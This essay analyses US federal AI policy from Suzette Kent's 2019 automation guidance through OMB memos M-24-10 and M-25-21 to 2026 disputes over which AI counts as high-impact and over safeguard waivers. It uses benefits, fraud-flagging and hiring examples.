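Kent wanted agencies to begin machine learning projects with a question. She told Carahsoft that the most powerful task in the first-year plan was for agencies to understand which questions they wanted to answer. Nextgov reported her saying at the AFCEA event that agencies advanced "much more quickly through the maturity cycle" if they ran pilots. This approach is sensible because an agency interested in disability claims can prepare that data first and leave its other records for later. A pilot on closed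 cases would also show where codes conflict or records are incomplete, without changing anyone's benefits.

Even a pilot uses real people's medical files, though, so the agency has to settle permission and security before it begins. It can reasonably use the pilot to learn about the data's classification, quality, volume and bias. If permission and security are settled first, "start now" is good advice for machine learning too, as long as the agency is willing to stop if the data proves unfit.

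### Whether data is still the hardest part

The Brookings study, published in April 2026, focuses mostly on other obstacles. It drew on the inventories of AI uses that agencies published from 2023 to 2025, federal job listings, and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies. It found that shortages of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust slowed adoption.

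The most concrete evidence is about staff. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government had advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. On culture, technologists who had expanded successful pilots stressed how much they had depended on a supervisor who gave them room to experiment. Funding is hard to plan because agencies start budgeting a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, and AI may change a great deal in that time.

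The study mentions data governance only in passing, as an obstacle that earlier research had covered. Because the study concentrated on what makes AI different from older technology, the brief mention is weak evidence that agencies have solved the problem. The inventories also have gaps, because agencies report their own uses, interpret the rules differently and often leave out how they developed a system.

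Agencies' own plans support Kent more. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed about 20 compliance plans from 2025 and found that data and IT infrastructure were again among the most common barriers. The Transportation Department listed a lack of "AI-ready data", and Veterans Affairs still had trouble accessing authoritative data sources. But the Energy Department repeated its 2024 complaints in almost the same words, so the problem may have persisted or someone may have reused the text. Officials may also find it easier to blame data than their own agency's culture.

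Kent and Brookings partly addressed different questions. Kent ranked data against policy and interagency capability by how much investment each needed, and never said that data was a harder problem than finding skilled people. At the Nvidia conference, she had also said that adoption would depend on the workforce's technical knowledge, which is close to what Brookings found.

The airplane comparison has held up less well. Reported uses of AI rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, while the data barriers agencies described in their plans hardly changed. Clearer reporting rules explain some of the increase. Agencies can also now use general-purpose language models that vendors have already trained, which likely explains some of it too. In 2025 several AI companies agreed to offer agencies their models for $1 or less over the following year, according to FedScoop. An employee can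 use such a model to summarize a document without anyone first organizing the agency's data, an option Kent did not have in 2018.

Her warning still applies to systems that depend on an agency's own records. The Social Security Administration reported 17 uses of AI that support service delivery and benefits processing, and was among the agencies that cited data as a barrier. Some of the 17 may be simple tools that need little data, but the agency is going ahead with any others using data that it considers a problem.

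Staff shortages probably limit agencies more than data does now, and they also make the data harder to fix, because people have to agree on the codes, correct the records and recheck old decisions for bias. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department technology official thought staff cuts had made even human review of AI unsustainable. A department that short of staff is unlikely to have experienced examiners free to recheck ten years of old files.

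## How cautious agencies should be

In each of three talks in 2019, Kent advised agencies to start using automated technologies at once, and to control each system more tightly the more serious the consequences of its output. At FedScoop's summit on 28 March, for example, she said OMB would be "very aggressive" in encouraging agencies to "just get started", and announced a policy that would match controls to consequences, according to FedScoop's *White House’s Kent previews federal automation policy in IT modernization talk*.

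Kent did not think the two halves conflicted. At the ServiceNow Federal Summit, she said the policy would help agencies "move faster", because some still had questions about automation. This makes sense, since an official who doesn't know which controls apply to a project may well put it off.

### What the automation policy was to contain

No single speech described the whole policy. According to FedScoop, MeriTalk and GovLoop's *Federal CIO Defines ‘Guardrails’ to Speed AI Adoption*, OMB planned to:

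- define the automated technologies it wanted agencies to focus on, and match types of automation to types of work
- tell agencies when to use automation and how to judge whether a tool was fit for a task
- identify the uses where employees were most comfortable with software suggesting decisions
- set oversight requirements, including inspection, examination of data and control of models, in line with the consequences.

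Kent wanted the policy to make services more effective, increase public trust through transparency, prepare employees for new roles and tell industry what the government expected.

The item about employees' comfort fits poorly with the rest. An examiner may be comfortable with software that suggests denying a claim, but the applicant is the one harmed if the suggestion is wrong.

The policy covered only civilian agencies, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had their own. In May 2019, Rivers reported that OMB was still working out which rules could apply across the government and which it should leave to each agency. That is hard to decide for a rule about consequences, because although OMB can tell every agency to be stricter when more is at stake, the Medicare agency knows far better what a late payment does to a small clinic.

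### Merging reports and deciding entitlements

At the AI World Government conference, Kent distinguished merging three reports from deciding on "a privilege or an entitlement", a contrast that shows why the rule makes sense.

Kent was right to want more control over software whose errors can do serious harm before they are corrected. If software drops a row while merging a budget office's three monthly spending reports, an analyst can compare the result with the originals and run it again. But an applicant wrongly denied a disability benefit by software may miss rent payments long before an appeal succeeds.

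But her examples also differ in complexity. According to MeriTalk, she called merging reports "less complex" and described the entitlement decision as weighing "a wide variety of variables". She seems to have expected complexity and consequences to increase together. FedScoop reported that she wanted to build policy around low-level automation such as RPA first, then apply it to "more powerful technologies". In FedScoop's *U.S. CIO Kent wants agencies ‘just to start’ using AI, emerging tech*, she described agencies as "moving up that ladder" of technologies.

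Complexity and consequences can easily come apart:

| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Simple software | Merging three reports | Copying an income figure into a benefits file |
| Complex software | Adjusting light and water for experimental crops | Deciding a citizen's entitlement |

On the GAO podcast, Kent mentioned federal experiments with AI in hydroponics. If the model gets the light wrong, the agency may lose some plants.

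An error in the benefits file would be more serious. A bot might copy applicants' monthly income from a wage database, then start copying annual income into the monthly field after someone redesigns the database screen. A household that earns $24,000 a year would appear to earn $24,000 a month and lose its benefit. A clerk could make the same mistake on one file, but the bot would repeat it on every file until someone noticed.

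The agency could prevent this without advanced research by comparing a sample of files with the database every day, rejecting implausible incomes and stopping the bot if denials suddenly rise. A system needs more checking when its errors have more serious consequences, and the kind of checking that will work depends on the technology.

Some simple statistical models have serious consequences too. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes a Veterans Affairs score that sorts patients by health risk as simple but high-impact. The score uses logistic regression, a standard formula that combines weighted factors into a probability.

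### A fraud flag that stops a payment

Kent said in July 2019 that using AI to find fraud was "pretty explainable" because "we know how that was supposed to go". She had a point. If a clinic bills for treating a patient who was in a hospital elsewhere that day, an investigator can easily explain why the claim looked wrong.

An explainable flag can still do a lot of harm. Suppose an agency receives a million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and its model catches 90% of the fraud while wrongly flagging only 2% of legitimate claims:

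- fraudulent claims flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- legitimate claims flagged: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

More than two-thirds of the flagged claims are legitimate. If each flag automatically halts payment, 19,800 legitimate claims go unpaid until someone reviews them. In the GAO podcast, Persons wanted oversight of the Medicare agency's claims algorithms partly for this reason.

The agency could instead send the same model's flags to investigators while the payments go out. Honest clinics would then get their money on time, though the agency might never recover some of what it paid to dishonest ones. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so to judge the consequences, an agency also has to look at what happens after the model produces a result.

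### The difficult middle

Kent described the problem most carefully in July 2019, at an event of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government. Billy Mitchell of WorkScoop reported her view that agencies were doing a "phenomenal job" with the "easy stuff", mostly automating simple manual work, while some had jumped ahead to complicated and exciting applications. Progress was slower on projects between these extremes, in which an agency changes a whole business process or service.

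She explained that such a change crosses many organizational boundaries. The agency has to rethink its staffing, its dealings with customers, how it collects data and what the regulations allow. It also has to retrain more of its employees. A bot that copies figures requires very little of this, so an agency that starts with bots will learn to run them but get little practice at redesigning a service.

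The 2020 report from the Federal RPA Community of Practice fits her account. It rated each program in eight areas on a five-level scale. The programs did best at finding new tasks to automate, averaging 3.7, and worst at adding more advanced tools, averaging 1.5. Most programs scored zero in that last area, so either a minority scored much higher or the average left out the zeros.

The low score only partly measures AI, because the category began with software that reads printed text from images and included machine learning only at its most advanced level. An agency's AI specialists may also have worked outside its RPA program. Still, the score suggests that few RPA programs had moved on to more advanced technology by the time Kent left office.

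### What an explanation has to do

Kent also said at the July event that AI used closer to services and decisions about people would need a way of explaining results that was "very different than what we have today". She said that explaining a result to scientists differs from explaining why someone was chosen to receive a food benefit.

Scientists want to know how a model works in general, including what data it used, how often it is wrong and whether others can reproduce the result. An applicant needs the reasons for one decision. Learning that the system is 97% accurate would not help her much. If the agency tells her that it counted her income as $24,000 a month, she can see the mistake and send in a pay slip.

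Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who chaired a House task force on AI, said at the Bipartisan Policy Center event in October 2019 that neural networks had proved useful in laboratories because scientists can test their predictions, according to Federal News Network. By contrast, he said, if a lender's neural network turns down a mortgage applicant who insists he would have repaid the loan, "you never get to test that".

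Foster's point is about evidence as much as explanation. A lender that rejects everyone the model rates as risky will never find out how many of them would have repaid, so the model's mistakes stay hidden even if the lender can explain exactly how the model rated each applicant.

Many benefit decisions are easier to check. A reviewer can verify, for example, whether a household's income is below a legal limit. An agency can only partly check its fraud flags, since an investigation can settle whether a flagged claim was fraudulent, but the agency learns much less about the claims it never flagged. An agency should therefore be more cautious with predictions it cannot check later than with software that applies a known rule, even when both affect the same benefit.

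### Kent's position in 2020

By July 2020 Kent was putting more emphasis on caution. In the GAO podcast, she called AI "very early in the journey" and wanted the government to proceed with both caution and excitement. She said AI could move faster than many other technologies, so officials had to be "very vigilant" in giving everyone a voice in how the government used it. She wanted the people who receive services to be "at the table" but did not explain how. A benefits agency, for example, would have to decide whether to consult applicants before it built a system or only hear their complaints afterwards.

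The change may partly reflect the setting, since she was speaking to auditors rather than at a technology conference. She had also had another year to see what agencies were doing.

Kent said the government's uses of AI should be "traceable, repeatable, and explainable", and that agencies "have to be able to prove those things". Roughly, a result is traceable if the agency can follow it back to the data and software that produced it, and repeatable if the same inputs produce it again. These are good requirements, and they make mistakes easier to find if someone checks. But the income bot could meet all three and still be wrong, because it copies the same wrong figure every time and anyone who checks can see where the figure came from.

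### Whether AI still requires human direction

Kent also said in the podcast that AI "still requires human direction, human construction", and data that humans had put together. She said the people directing it were "deeply involved" in the process, which was a fair description of federal AI in 2020.

The AI agents of 2026 can plan and carry out a series of steps without a person approving each one. People still choose the goals and decide what an agent may access, but an agency can now choose to do without their close involvement in the work itself.

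At least one official wants to let AI agents run without a person. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, considered human review unsustainable after the staff cuts. According to Will, he said on 21 October 2026 that he wanted agents to "do the work, and then report back to us". He wanted them to have "minimal privileges" and to run without a person only where the agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks and monitored them continuously.

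Rojas was speaking for himself at a conference, mainly about IT and security. Other officials disagreed. Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, favored keeping humans in the loop and said that whoever gives a child a gun remains responsible for the consequences.

Rojas's conditions limit the damage an agent can do to a network, but they would not catch an agent that misjudges an applicant's claim while staying within its permissions. Under Kent's rule, an agency could reasonably let an agent sort software updates with those conditions in place. An agency that lacks the staff to review benefit decisions should keep agents out of them.

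The federal rules anticipate such systems. OMB's current memorandum on agency AI, M-25-21, covers fully autonomous software as well as software that people supervise.

### What became of the promised policy

OMB seems never to have issued the automation policy that Kent promised. In November 2020, four months after she left, it published M-21-06, a memorandum on how agencies should regulate AI outside the government, but this excluded the government's own use of AI.

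Later rules also suggest that her policy never appeared. According to Friedler and Selbst, a 2020 law required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and Congress essentially repeated the order in 2022 because OMB still had not issued a memorandum. It issued the first one on 28 March 2024. This evidence is indirect, and OMB could have circulated a draft or a narrower document on RPA. But Congress would have had little reason to ask again if a government-wide policy on AI had been in force.

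Agencies that started in June 2019 on Kent's advice waited almost five years for government-wide rules that set stricter controls for AI uses with more serious consequences. In the meantime, privacy law and the agencies' own policies applied. The delay mattered mainly for models that help decide what people are entitled to.

### The rules that followed

The idea of matching controls to risk reached federal policy. In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for agencies' use of AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* credits two orders from his first term with introducing risk-based principles and requiring agencies to list their uses of AI.

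OMB Director Shalanda Young turned principles into detailed requirements in M-24-10, a memorandum titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She cited the 2020 law among her authorities and required extra safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety.

The second Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025 but kept much of the structure. The new memo merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave less priority to bias and equity. Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies that their risk practices should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use", which is very close to what Kent said in 2019.

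The similarity does not show that Kent influenced the 2024 memorandum. Friedler and Selbst trace it to a decade of work on civil rights and AI by researchers, advocates and officials, which led to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Friedler worked on both documents, so she knows the history firsthand but may give her own side more credit. Fitting controls to risk is also a common idea that several groups could easily have reached separately.

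Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, have someone independent review that assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. They must also train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Where appropriate, they must also let the public send feedback, which gives applicants some of the voice Kent wanted for them. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system unless it gets a waiver.

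These rules handle the earlier cases unevenly:

- Software that decides entitlements is presumptively high-impact.
- So is fraud detection in government services, if it is a principal basis for the agency's action.
- A simple logistic regression counts as AI, so its simplicity does not exempt it.
- The income bot escapes, because Vought's definition of AI excludes RPA and other software that only follows human-written rules.

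General rules for federal computer systems still apply to the bot, but Kent's planned policy, which covered RPA and AI together, would have suited this case better.

M-25-21 also lets agencies follow Kent's advice to start. It exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people opt out where possible and follow the practices where practicable. This compromise is sensible for a trial on closed claims but riskier for live ones, because a wrongful denial hurts an applicant just as much during a pilot.

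### How the rules stood in late 2026

M-25-21 was still in force in the second half of 2026, and its deadline for agencies to document the high-impact safeguards had passed in April. In September Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added contract terms for large language models. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

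The main dispute was over which systems count as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review is the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

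Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision without formally making it. He is right to worry, because OPM's argument works if the official studies each application, but an official with 400 AI summaries to review in a week will probably accept most of the recommendations. The agency will then have skipped the testing that could show whether those recommendations are any good. An agency could use the same reasoning to exempt a fraud-flagging tool by having a clerk approve each halted payment.

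Waivers are the other weak point. M-25-21 lets a chief AI officer waive safeguards for a specific system if they would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer has to justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI, and so has some incentive to be lenient. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates".

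The Department of Homeland Security went further in a directive that took effect in September 2026. Its chief AI officer may waive any requirement, including bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the reporting duties in M-25-21 should still apply when the department waives one of OMB's safeguards, but not necessarily when it waives one of its own bans. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer could lift a ban without an independent privacy or civil rights review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiration date.
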